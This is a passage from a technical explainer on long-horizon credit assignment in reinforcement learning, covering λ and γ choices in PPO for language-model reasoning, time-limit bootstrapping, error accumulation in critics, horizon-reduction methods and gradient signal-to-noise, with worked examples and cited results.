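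With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, the original version of PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and GRPO scored 35.8%. Yuan and colleagues then kept the critic at λ = 1 and varied λ for the policy:

| Policy λ (critic λ = 1) | AIME accuracy | Score on GPQA, a science question set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 46.9% |

The drop at λ = 1 fits their explanation that policy updates are sensitive to noise. The good result at λ = 0.95 is more surprising, because the final reward has almost no direct weight on tokens before the last hundred or so. Either the pretrained critic passed useful credit to earlier tokens, or training the ends of the answers was enough to raise the score. The results don't show which explanation is right.

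They also don't show how much the decay in the critic's targets hurts performance. Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 41.9% to 29.4% when they removed the separate λ values. But that version's AIME and GPQA scores match those in the λ = 1 row above, which suggests that it used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. If so, the comparison measures only how much a lower λ helps the policy.

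Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy update can use any critic without adding bias. Their derivation removes the prediction for the current state, which is harmless, but keeps the predictions for later states. Those later predictions add bias when λ is below 1 and the critic is wrong. In the ten-action chain, for example, the critic that always predicts 0 reduces the gap from 1 to 0.39.

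### Values of λ very close to 1

The table skips the values between λ = 0.99, where the time constant is only 100 tokens, and λ = 1, where there is no decay. This range matters for long answers. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *LE CRITIQUE* that several studies share this gap. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model widely credited with popularising training without a critic, compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 for long answers. A poor result at 0.95 would be weak evidence against milder decay.

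Venkatraman and colleagues chose λ from the length of the answer instead. They wanted the first token of an 8,192-token answer to receive about 40% of the final reward's signal, so they set λ = 0.4^(1/8192), or about 0.999888. This gives a time constant of about 8,900 tokens. A token 1,000 places before the end receives 89% of the signal, compared with practically nothing at λ = 0.95.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared this value with λ = 1 in a small experiment, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a mixture of automatically generated reasoning puzzles. The lower λ led to significantly higher rewards, both with an ordinary critic and with one that was given the correct answer during training. The experiment covered only two runs per setting and one group of tasks, and they used λ = 1 for all their main experiments. But the two values differ by only about one part in 9,000, so the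 result is still useful evidence that a small change in λ can matter.

By the same rule, longer answers need a λ closer to 1. Keeping 40% of the signal requires λ ≈ 0.9991 across 1,000 tokens and λ ≈ 0.99997 across 32,000. If a developer allows longer answers without changing λ, the training horizon covers a smaller share of those answers.

### The reported instability at λ = 1

The simplest way to keep distant rewards is to set λ to 1, but Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) advise against this in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* and call λ < 1 critical for robust PPO training.

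Fatemi and colleagues also argue that PPO encourages long wrong answers and short correct ones. At λ = 0.95, the weights of the final error add up to at most 1/(1−λ) = 20 over all the tokens in an answer. PPO then averages the loss over the tokens, so the final reward contributes less to it as the answer grows. A wrong answer with a negative reward therefore has a smaller loss when it is longer, while a correct answer has a more negative, and so lower, loss when it is shorter.

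This claim concerns the size of the loss, but the policy update follows the loss's gradient with the advantages held fixed, so a lower loss on longer answers doesn't by itself push the policy towards them. Fatemi and colleagues report a strong correlation between length and loss when training on four problems that the model never solved, but this doesn't establish which caused the other.

For λ = 1, they prove a bound on the effect of critic errors that grows in proportion to the answer's length. If the prediction can change by up to 0.01 per token, the bound for an 8,000-token answer is about 40. This bound is very loose because the changes largely cancel at λ = 1, leaving only the difference between two predictions. If the critic's predictions always lie between −1 and 1, that difference can't exceed 2 for an answer of any length.

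In their run on four unsolved problems, the critic's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout. In another run, on four problems that the model could sometimes solve, the targets fell too low early on, and training took significantly more steps to shorten the answers than in a run with λ below 1. However, the run with lower λ used eight problems, so λ was not the only difference.

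The growing targets are hard to explain from λ alone. With γ = λ = 1 and a single final reward, the target for every token equals that reward, here −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues' formula for the target omits the current token's prediction error, and when that error is included, all the predictions cancel. Something else in the training set-up, such as an extra penalty or a detail of the code, must have contributed to the growth.

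Other groups have trained successfully at λ = 1, including Wang and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues in their main experiments. The evidence that λ = 1 makes learning slower or noisier is stronger than the evidence that it makes PPO unstable. At λ = 1, the final reward enters every token's advantage at full strength, along with all the chance variation in the rest of the answer.

Fatemi and colleagues also prefer to encourage short answers with λ rather than γ, because a γ below 1 would reduce the value of a correct answer that needs a long chain of reasoning.

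### Time limits that the algorithm treats as endings

A training run usually stops each episode after a fixed number of steps and starts a new one. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when the cart's shift ends at five o'clock. Often it is there only to expose the agent to more varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that algorithms commonly fail to distinguish these two kinds of limit.

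The difference affects the critic's target after a step with reward r that leads to state s′. If s′ is a terminal state, no more rewards can follow, so the target is r. If a time limit cut the episode short, more rewards would have followed, so the target should be r + γV(s′). Code that uses r in both cases trains the critic as if no rewards could follow the time limit.

A task with one state and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. If training stops every 200 steps and treats each stop as a true ending, a critic whose inputs don't include the elapsed time learns as if every step had a 1-in-200 chance of ending the task. One-step bootstrapping then settles at 1/(1 − 0.999 × 0.995), or about 167. The time limit acts as an additional discount factor of 0.995, which shortens the nominal horizon of 1,000 steps to about 167.

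Pardo and colleagues call the corrected method *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They illustrate it in a grid where one corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20, each move subtracts 1, and training episodes last at most three steps. The uncorrected agent always heads for the nearer rewarded corner, even when that corner is too far away to reach in time. The corrected agent heads for the corner with the reward of 50, even from cells more than three steps away.

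No single episode contains such a journey. The agent learns it in pieces because episodes start in random cells. The critic learns a value of 50 − 1 = 49 for a cell next to the better corner. It can then use that prediction in an episode that starts one cell further away, where it learns a value of −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. The value spreads outward from cell to cell, so the training horizon becomes longer than the episode.

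The method also worked on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Pardo and colleagues trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Hopping is a favourable case because the motion repeats, so a state at step 10,000 looks much like one at step 100.

The cart's wheel is a harder case because the breakdown comes 600 steps after the damage. If every episode starts with a new wheel and lasts 200 steps, no episode will include the breakdown. The critic never trains on a badly worn wheel, so its prediction at the time limit doesn't account for the breakdown. Partial-episode bootstrapping would help only if some episodes started with a worn wheel.

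When the time limit is part of the task, the agent's input should include the remaining time. Otherwise, two states that look identical can have very different values, depending on whether 5 or 500 steps remain. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which an agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or jump once for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last step, but an agent that can't tell the time can't do this, so it does best to stay put.

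Including the time also made training more stable. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without it on 19 simulated-robot tasks, most of them limited to 1,000 steps. At γ = 1, PPO without the time often diverged, because the critic had to fit one value to states with very different amounts of reward still to come. Some apparent failures of γ = 1 therefore come from not representing the time limit. This can't explain all of the failures, since Zhang and colleagues included the time step and still usually got better results with γ below 1.

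When Hopper could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained a little extra distance but left it falling. That is the best policy if the task ends there, but a bad one if the robot has to keep going.

### Gradients truncated through time

Some training methods calculate a gradient by working backwards through a sequence of computations. In a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next, the algorithm finds how a parameter affected the error at step 1,000 by multiplying the slopes of all the intermediate steps. This takes a lot of memory, so programmers often stop after a fixed number of steps, say 100. The gradient then counts effects that appear within 100 steps in full and omits later ones, unless something like a critic estimates what lies beyond the cut.

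The same problem arises in *meta-optimisation*, where one training process tunes the settings of another. It is typically used to choose the learning rate, the size of the steps in stochastic gradient descent. Running the inner training to completion for every adjustment would take a lot of computation, so the outer process may score each choice by the error a few steps later. This can produce *short-horizon bias*, a bias towards settings that reduce the error soon but hinder later progress.

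A simple model with two parameters, x and y, shows how. Let the error be ½(x² + 0.01y²), which is steep in x and nearly flat in y. The measured slope for x contains random noise with a variance of 1, and the slope for y is exact. After some training at a learning rate of 0.5, x is fluctuating around its best value of 0, which adds 0.17 to the error on average. Progress on y is slow, and it is still at 10, which adds 0.5.

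Cutting the learning rate to 0.05 quickly calms the fluctuations in x, but makes progress on y ten times slower. The expected errors are:

| Choice of learning rate | Error after 10 steps | Error after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it at 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Cut it to 0.05 immediately | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Keep it at 0.5, then cut it for the last 10 steps | 0.62 | 0.095 |

Cutting the learning rate immediately gives a lower error after 10 steps. After 300 steps, its error is twice that of leaving the rate alone and four times that of cutting it at the end. Reconsidering the choice every 10 steps doesn't help, because an outer process that compares the two rates by the error 10 steps later picks 0.05 every time and finishes with an error of 0.38.

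## How learned value estimates lose sight of distant rewards

An accurate critic can make up for the decay that λ introduces, but it has to learn its predictions first. A critic that bootstraps learns about a distant reward only through a chain of its own estimates for the states in between. Even with a higher γ, training may stop before the reward affects the early estimates, or small errors along the chain may add up until they hide its effect.

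### One state per backup

Suppose a corridor leads the cart to a loading bay, where it delivers a parcel for a reward of 1 and its shift ends. The cart makes the delivery from state 0, state 1 is one move earlier, and so on. The critic is a table with one estimate per state, all starting at zero. Each sweep applies the temporal-difference rule once to every state, using the estimates from the previous sweep. Researchers call each update a *backup* because it passes value back from a state to the one before it.

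With a step size η of 1, the first sweep raises the estimate for state 0 to 1. The estimate for state 1 stays at zero because its target uses the old estimate for state 0. It rises to γ in the second sweep, and the estimate for state 2 rises to γ² in the third. The estimate for state 600 stays at zero until sweep 601. *GTRL* (2026), a paper on goal-reaching agents, gives the general rule that learning about a goal T steps away takes on the order of T backups.

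A smaller step size slows this down. The rule for state d is

V(d) ← (1−η) V(d) + ηγ V(d−1)

so each sweep keeps a share 1−η of the old estimate and takes a share η from the next state along. These shares behave like probabilities. Imagine a marker that starts at state d and, in each sweep, moves one state towards the bay with probability η. It needs d successes to reach state 0 and one more to collect the reward. After m sweeps, therefore,

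V(d) = γᵈ × (probability of at least d+1 successes in m trials, each with probability η)

The factor γᵈ is the correct value, and the probability is the share of it that the critic has learned. With η = 0.1 and m = 500, the number of successes averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. For γ = 0.999, this gives:

| Steps to the reward | Correct value | Share learned | Estimate after 500 sweeps |
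|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 99.9% | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 92% | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 46% | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.90 | about 10⁻⁹ % | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 600 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The critic's reach is about 50 steps, although the nominal horizon is 1,000. Setting γ to 1 would only raise the estimate at 50 steps from 0.44 to 0.46. For γ this close to 1, the reach is roughly ηm, so it depends on the amount of training.

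The wheel breaks 600 steps after the cart's shortcut, so it could affect the critic's estimate only if there were 601 successes in 500 trials, which is impossible. A policy that relies on the critic for everything beyond the next few steps therefore trains as if the wheel never broke. The critic would need about 6,400 sweeps to learn 95% of the break's effect.

If the algorithm starts at the bay, works backwards and uses each new estimate immediately, a single sweep with η = 1 fills in the whole corridor. With η = 0.1, the order of the updates matters little. After 500 sweeps, working backwards gives a reach of about 55 steps instead of 50, because each update still moves an estimate only a tenth of the way to its target.

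### What neural networks change

A neural network shares its parameters between states, so raising the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for states that look similar. If the cart's input includes its distance to the bay, the network may learn from the last few metres that closer is better, and apply this to the whole corridor long before the chain of backups has covered it. The formula for the table is then too pessimistic. But generalisation can spread a wrong value just as fast, and it helps little when states with similar inputs have unrelated values.

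Target networks slow the spread of rewards to earlier states. Many algorithms calculate their targets from an older copy of the critic, the *target network*, because training is unstable when the targets move with every update. If the algorithm refreshes the copy every 1,000 updates, a critic without generalisation can pass a reward back by at most one state per refresh. After 100,000 updates, the reward has reached at most 100 states. Other algorithms move the copy slightly towards the current critic after every update. If each move covers 0.5% of the gap, the copy lags behind by about 200 updates on average. Over a chain of 600 states, these lags add up to about 120,000 updates, on top of the time the network needs to fit each new value.

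Slow spread is at least curable in principle, since more training extends the reach. Errors in the estimates are harder to get rid of.

### Errors that add up along the chain

Suppose every backup leaves the estimate 0.01 too high. State 0 is then off by 0.01, state 1 is off by γ times that error plus another 0.01, and so on. At γ = 0.999, the error 600 steps from the reward is about 4.5, and on a longer chain it approaches 0.01/(1−γ) = 10. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error at 600 steps would be about 0.19.

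Some common algorithms systematically overestimate returns. Q-learning trains a function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and its target uses the highest Q value available in the next state. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that happen to be too high. In *offline* reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings, the highest estimate may also belong to an action missing from the recordings. *GTRL* points out that the algorithm then has no data to correct that estimate.

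The policy depends on which action has the higher estimated value, so an error that raises every action's value equally does no harm. Errors do harm when they are large compared with the true difference between actions, which can be tiny when the goal is far away. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks that give a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. At γ = 0.99, a state 1,000 steps from the goal and a state 975 steps from it both have a value of almost exactly −100. Discounting shrinks the difference between them to about 0.001, so a critic that is wrong by 0.01 can easily rank them in the wrong order. A more accurate critic can distinguish states farther from the goal.

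More data reduces sampling error, but the targets still depend on the critic's own predictions. A larger network may make a smaller error at each backup, but that error has to keep shrinking as tasks get longer to maintain the same accuracy. If the errors all have the same sign and γ is 1, they must be a tenth of the size for a chain ten times as long.

### A lock with up to 4,096 digits

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested how much this matters in practice. They began with an artificial task, a combination lock with H states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The order of the states and the right actions are random, so a network gains little from giving similar inputs similar values.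 They set γ to 1, which rules out discounting as the reason for any failure.

They compared two versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. The ordinary version bootstrapped after one observed reward. The *n-step* version bootstrapped after 64, which cuts the number of backups by a factor of 64, from about 4,096 to 64 when H = 4,096. Each version trained on data that evenly covered the actions or sequences it needed.

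As H grew from 256 to 4,096, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. The two had similar temporal-difference errors, so their estimates were about equally consistent with their targets. But one-step DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end of the lock. A developer watching only the training error would have missed this difference. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped one-step DQN little or not at all.

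Park and colleagues attribute the gap to accumulated errors. Slow spread could produce the same pattern, because states that the updates haven't reached can also have estimates that agree with each other but are badly wrong. This seems less likely on a rough calculation. Their target network moved 0.5% per update, which adds a total lag of about 0.8 million updates over a chain of 4,096 states, and they trained for 5 million. Slow spread would remain a good explanation only if fitting the new values along the chain took several times longer than that lag.

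### A billion recorded steps

The main experiments used four simulated robot tasks from OGBench, a set of benchmarks for offline learning. In one, a robot arm must move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve "Lights Out" puzzles, one with 20 buttons and one with 24. In the fourth, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze. Park and colleagues recorded scripted robots doing random things in each environment, such as pressing buttons in any order, and built datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps. Offline studies normally use about 1 million steps.

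They made the tasks easier without shortening them, giving the agent exact positions rather than camera images and leaving out test goals too unlike the recordings. They set γ to 0.999 and trained each method for 5 million updates.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and all of them scored zero on the eight-cube task. The same methods did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using recordings from the same scripts, so poor coverage in the recordings probably doesn't explain the failures.

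Park and colleagues then tried nine remedies on SAC+BC, the most promising standard method, which trains a policy against a one-step critic and penalises it for straying from the recorded actions. The remedies were networks with up to 591 million parameters (35 times the usual size), transformers, a more flexible policy, ten critics instead of two, weight decay, other learning rates, other target-network rates, larger batches and 25 million updates. Some helped, especially in the maze, but none worked as well in general as shortening the chain. They acknowledge that an even larger network with a lower learning rate might have done better, but the largest one already took eight days to train.

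### What shortening the chain achieved

The "horizon reduction" that worked for Park and colleagues is misleadingly named, because it reduced the number of backups and did not discard distant rewards. They used n-step targets, with n = 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks, so a reward 1,000 steps away reaches the present through 40 or 20 backups. They left γ at 0.999, which keeps the nominal horizon the same, while the training horizon can become longer.

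They also shortened the policy's task. Even with perfect values, a policy has to learn which joint movement suits every combination of current state and distant goal. In a *hierarchical* policy, one part picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and another picks the movements that lead there. Their own method, SHARSA, combines this kind of policy with an n-step critic. The upper part of the policy proposes 32 subgoals, and the critic picks the best. Double SHARSA also uses a critic to choose the movements.

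The table gives success rates after full training, with a billion recorded steps for the puzzles and cubes and 10 million for the maze. Flow BC is a pure imitation method without a critic.

| Method | What it shortens | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 16% | 16% | 0% | 25% |
| n-step SAC+BC | Chain of backups | 71% | 36% | 0% | 82% |
| Flow BC | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
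| Hierarchical flow BC | Policy's task | 5% | 4% | 27% | 22% |
| SHARSA | Both | 96% | 71% | 21% | 65% |
| Double SHARSA | Both | 98% | 72% | 16% | 85% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, since they use the same network and differ mainly in the number of observed rewards in the target. On the 20-button puzzle, one-step SAC+BC scored 17%, 19%, 19% and 16% as the dataset grew from a million steps to a billion, while the n-step version scored 0%, 40%, 71% and 71%. The n-step version, which has the shorter chain, did worse with little data but was the only one of the two to benefit from more.

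No method mastered all four tasks, and the critic was not the only obstacle. On the eight cubes, n-step learning still scored zero and only the hierarchical methods made progress. More data didn't always help those methods either, as SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion.

n-step targets have a cost of their own. The n observed rewards depend on what the recorded robot did next. If it made a good turn and then dawdled, the target blames the turn for the dawdling. The method therefore works best when the recordings are close to optimal over short stretches, and someone has to choose n for each task.

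### When short segments lose the answer

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can destroy information that no amount of data will restore. They consider algorithms that learn only from recorded segments of a fixed length H.

In the simplest example, the agent starts by choosing left or right. Both choices lead into the same corridor, which offers no further choices and no rewards until the end, where the agent receives 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The algorithm trains on segments of H steps that begin after the first choice and stop before the final reward. These segments are identical whichever way the agent went, so even with unlimited data and a perfect network, the algorithm can't distinguish the good policy from the bad one.

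The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The segments leave out the action that the agent has to learn. The environment must also store the first choice to give the right reward, and the segments must omit that stored information. If the state showed which way the agent had gone, and the recordings included the start and the end, bootstrapping could carry the reward back from one segment to the next. The n-step methods of Park and colleagues do this. Nidadala and Guthi list n-step returns among the methods at risk, but this example doesn't apply to an n-step critic that receives the full state.

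Another of their examples concerns algorithms that add up the rewards in a segment and ignore everything afterwards. A greedy action earns 1 at each step but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, acting greedily earns 11 within the segment and −89 overall, while a patient policy earns 0. With more data, the algorithm chooses the greedy policy more reliably. Here the algorithm fails because it does not predict later rewards, and an accurate bootstrapped value at the end of the segment would fix this.

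If the cart's state shows wheel wear, and some recordings show worn wheels breaking, bootstrapping can link the shortcut to the breakdown through short segments. If the state doesn't show wear, a single segment has to cover all 600 steps. Nidadala and Guthi use the term *H-sufficiency* for the condition that segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. They don't measure how often real datasets meet it.

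### Newer ways to shorten the chain

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to keep the benefit of n-step learning without its drawbacks. One of them, *action chunking*, trains the critic to score a sequence of h actions at once. The target combines the h rewards that followed with a prediction for the next sequence. Because the critic's input includes all h actions, poor actions that followed a good one no longer lower the good one's estimated value. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the accumulated error then scales with 1/(1−γʰ) instead of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999 and h = 25, that is about 40 instead of 1,000.

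The drawback is that the policy has to plan 25 actions in advance and carry them out without reacting to what happens. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) reduces this problem by having the critic score long sequences while the policy produces only the first part of each one.

Another approach treats k steps as a single transition and applies the discount once per transition. Dutenhefner and colleagues describe one such method, option-aware temporal abstraction, by Ahn and colleagues. It reduces the number of backups from d to about d/k and also weakens the discount, since applying γ once every k steps is like applying γ^(1/k) at every step. Ahn and colleagues found that changing the discount alone did not reproduce the method's gains, which is direct evidence that the length of the chain matters separately from γ.

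A long stride blurs nearby states, however. Dutenhefner and colleagues derive the difference in value between a state d steps from the goal and one that is Δ steps closer:

difference = γ^((d−Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1−γ)

For γ = 0.99 and Δ = 25, it comes to:

| Stride k | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A stride of 1 gives the clearest signal near the goal and almost none far away. For small Δ, the best stride is about −d ln γ, which is proportional to the distance d. Dutenhefner and colleagues therefore train one critic that takes the stride as an input, and combine its outputs at several strides when they train the policy. Across OGBench, the average success rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the best fixed-stride method.

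*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) computes the value of a long route by combining the values of shorter ones, instead of working backwards one stretch at a time. If an agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching a goal d steps away, the value is γᵈ, so the value of a route through a halfway point is the product of the values of its two halves. Once the critic has accurate values for all 500-step routes, one multiplication gives the value of a 1,000-step route. Ten rounds of doubling extend single-step values to 1,024 steps, whereas one-step bootstrapping needs about a thousand rounds.

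Choosing the halfway point is difficult. The product is correct only if the point lies on a shortest route, and a search over all states tends to find one whose value the critic has overestimated. Earlier methods of this kind failed on most robot tasks for that reason. Transitive RL considers only points that the robot passed through on its recorded path from the start to the goal.

The doubling method needs only ten rounds to estimate the length of a 1,000-step route, but its error may not shrink in proportion. Building the route from single steps takes 999 combinations in any order, so if each combination adds the same error to the estimated distance, the total is 999 times that error. The method is certainly faster, but it is more accurate only if the short distances are very accurate. Transitive RL gives short distances extra weight in training, which often improved its results.

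Park, Oberai and colleagues tested it on the maze and the two puzzles with a billion recorded steps:

| Learning rule | Maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step bootstrapping | 3% | 19% | 13% |
| Observed distances, no bootstrapping | 79% | 47% | 37% |
| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% |

In the maze, training on the observed distances worked as well as Transitive RL. n-step learning also matched it on every task, but only with n tuned separately for each.

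*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) makes the order of learning explicit. Its algorithm splits a recorded route repeatedly until only single steps remain, each with a known value of γ, and uses those to calculate the values of longer stretches. A separate part of the training then searches for routes better than the recorded ones.

These multiplication rules require a task with a single goal and predictable movements. If chance affects the outcome, a lucky recording can make a goal look closer than it usually is. The rules also don't fit the cart's problem, because the cart collects many parcels and is penalised for broken wheels along the way, so the value of a shift is not the product of the values of its halves. Park, Oberai and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could work for ordinary rewards.

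## Why noisy gradients learn near consequences first

An algorithm can avoid a critic's errors by crediting each action with the rewards that actually followed it, but many of those rewards are unrelated to the action. The unrelated rewards vary by chance, and training may end before the algorithm can distinguish a delayed consequence from that variation.

### Signal and noise in a policy update

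Suppose the cart chooses between aisles A and B with equal probability. Choosing A rather than B changes the return by Δ, and the total of the other rewards in the shift varies randomly with variance σ². One parameter sets the log-odds of A. After each shift, the algorithm subtracts the average return from the shift's return. It adds half the difference to the parameter if the cart chose A and subtracts half if it chose B. The average update is Δ/4, and its variance is σ²/4.

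The *signal-to-noise ratio* of a policy gradient is the squared length of the average update divided by the variance of the update, added up over all the parameters. Here it is

(Δ²/16) / (σ²/4) = Δ²/(4σ²)

Averaging over N independent shifts multiplies the ratio by N, so the cart needs 4σ²/Δ² shifts to reach a ratio of 1. At that point, the update has the right sign about 84% of the time. An effect half as large takes four times as many shifts.

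Now suppose the shift has 1,000 steps left, and the unrelated rewards at each step have a variance of 1. That is roughly the case if other causes break a wheel once every 400 steps at a cost of 20. The table compares a choice that earns 1 immediately with a choice that earns 1 after 600 steps, when the algorithm uses the observed discounted return:

| γ | Variance of the unrelated rewards | Shifts needed for the immediate effect | Shifts needed for the effect after 600 steps |
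|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49 | 200 | 34 million |
| 0.999 | 432 | 1,700 | 5,700 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

At γ = 1, the two effects are equally hard to learn because both are part of the same return and share its noise. A γ below 1 shrinks the distant effect and leaves the immediate one at full strength, so the algorithm learns the immediate one first. Raising γ from 0.99 to 1 makes the immediate effect about 20 times as hard to learn and the distant effect about 8,500 times easier.

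### The cost of a longer horizon when nothing is delayed

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this drawback with a task that has no delayed consequences. At every step, the agent sees a random handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and gets a reward of 1 for labelling it correctly and 0 otherwise. The label doesn't affect which digit comes next, so a γ of 0 would be ideal. A higher γ only mixes the rewards for later digits into each label's return.

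Setting γ = 1 − 2/(h+1) expresses the discount as a horizon length h. The average delay of rewards, weighted by the discount, then equals the average delay in an equally weighted window of h steps. A γ of 0.99 gives h = 199, about twice the nominal horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

For tasks with independent steps like this one, and with λ = 1 and separate networks for the policy and the critic, they show that the covariance matrix of the policy gradient is approximately

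Σ + Π (h + 1/h − 2)

The covariance matrix describes how much the gradient's components vary, separately and together. Σ is the noise present even at h = 1, which comes from chance in which digits appear and which labels the policy picks. Π measures the noise from crediting a label with the rewards for other digits. Neither matrix depends on h. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and close to h − 2 when h is large, so the noise grows almost linearly with h.

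The proof starts from the advantage estimate, which at λ = 1 is the current reward plus the discounted later rewards, minus the critic's prediction. The later rewards are independent of the current digit and label. The critic soon learns their average, and subtracting it leaves only their random variation. The variance of what is left is

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × Var(r) = γ²/(1−γ²) × Var(r) = ¼ (h + 1/h − 2) × Var(r)

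where Var(r) is the variance of a single reward. At γ = 0.99, this is 49 times Var(r). The update multiplies this random variation by the slope of the label's log-probability. The two are independent, so their product adds a separate term to the covariance. Π is therefore a quarter of Var(r) times the average product of the slopes. Hilton and colleagues call this a proof sketch, and it treats the noise in the critic's own predictions as negligible.

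Making the batch c times as large exactly offsets c times as much variance, so the number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should be a constant plus an amount proportional to h.

To test this, Hilton and colleagues trained networks of several sizes with a variant of PPO at ten values of h from 1 to 256, and counted the interactions needed to reduce the failure rate to 1%. Overall, the counts followed a straight line closely, but the fit was worse for short horizons and for larger networks. At the shortest horizons, the agent needed fewer interactions as h increased, which contradicts the formula. They suspect that their training settings caused this, such as the learning-rate schedule or a reward-scaling step that changed the relative strength of other terms in the objective.

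The experiment shows that a longer horizon makes even immediate consequences slower to learn. It can't show how agents learn delayed consequences, since the task has none. In real tasks, unlike this one, the critic can often predict part of the later reward from the state, and that part adds no noise. Hilton and colleagues add that in realistic tasks, the part of the data requirement that doesn't depend on h may never become negligible, in which case doubling h would less than double the data required.

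They speculate that the horizon that matters for a task depends on how long rewards lag behind the actions the agent is currently learning, and that γ sets only an upper bound. The lag may grow during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. A network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digit task at h = 1. They consider horizon length a plausible explanation for such differences, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

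### Unrelated rewards between an action and its payoff

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built tasks in which the payoff comes late. In one, the agent can pick up a key, then spends a long time collecting apples before reaching a door that only the key opens, with a reward behind it. The apples also earn points, but the number available does not depend on the key.

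For the agent's behaviour before the apples, they derive an approximate signal-to-noise ratio at γ = 1:

ratio ≈ (squared length of the average update) / (variance of the apple rewards × C + variance of the update without apples)

C depends on the policy but not on the rewards. The apples increase the denominator but don't affect the numerator, because their average reward is the same whether or not the agent took the key.

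The experiments agreed with the formula. When the apple rewards varied little, an agent with an ordinary recurrent network and γ = 1 learned to fetch the key. Its performance fell steadily as Hung and colleagues increased the variance.

In another task, the agent searches two rooms for a coloured square, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then picks the matching colour from four squares for a reward of 10. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ close enough to 1 learned to search. When each apple was worth 1 point, an agent with γ = 0.998 still learned, but more slowly. When each was worth 5 points, all the standard agents failed to learn the search. Performance also collapsed when the variance of the apple rewards increased but their average stayed the same, so the apples' higher value was not the only cause of the failures.

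At 5 points per apple, the variance was 630, a standard deviation of about 25 points. A random guess among the four squares earns 2.5 points on average, so seeing the colour is worth up to 7.5 points. If a single decision determined whether the agent saw it, the formula for the two aisles would give a ratio of 1 after about 45 episodes. But a search consists of many small movements. A movement that raises the chance of seeing the square by 2 percentage points is worth 0.15 points, and learning its effect would take about 112,000 episodes.

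In an easier version of the task, the agent starts in front of the coloured square and only has to remember it. An agent with an external memory solved this with γ = 0.96, a nominal horizon of 25 steps, despite the 30 seconds of apples before the choice. Choosing the right square is rewarded almost immediately, so this policy needs a long memory but not a long horizon.

Hung and colleagues' remedy, *temporal value transport*, uses the agent's memory to assign credit across the apple phase. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, the algorithm adds the agent's current value prediction to the reward at that moment. In the key task, the resulting return had nearly a hundred times less variance before the apples than the undiscounted return. The agent learned both tasks, including the search with 5-point apples. However, the method can credit the wrong moment when a task needs no long-range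 learning, and the agent did slightly worse with it than without it on one of the ordinary tasks tested.

### Payoffs that need a whole chain of successes

A distant reward can also be hard to learn from because the agent rarely gets it. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues studied this in *H1* (2025) with chains of school mathematics problems, in which each answer supplies a number for the next. The language model got a reward of 1 only if the final answer was correct.

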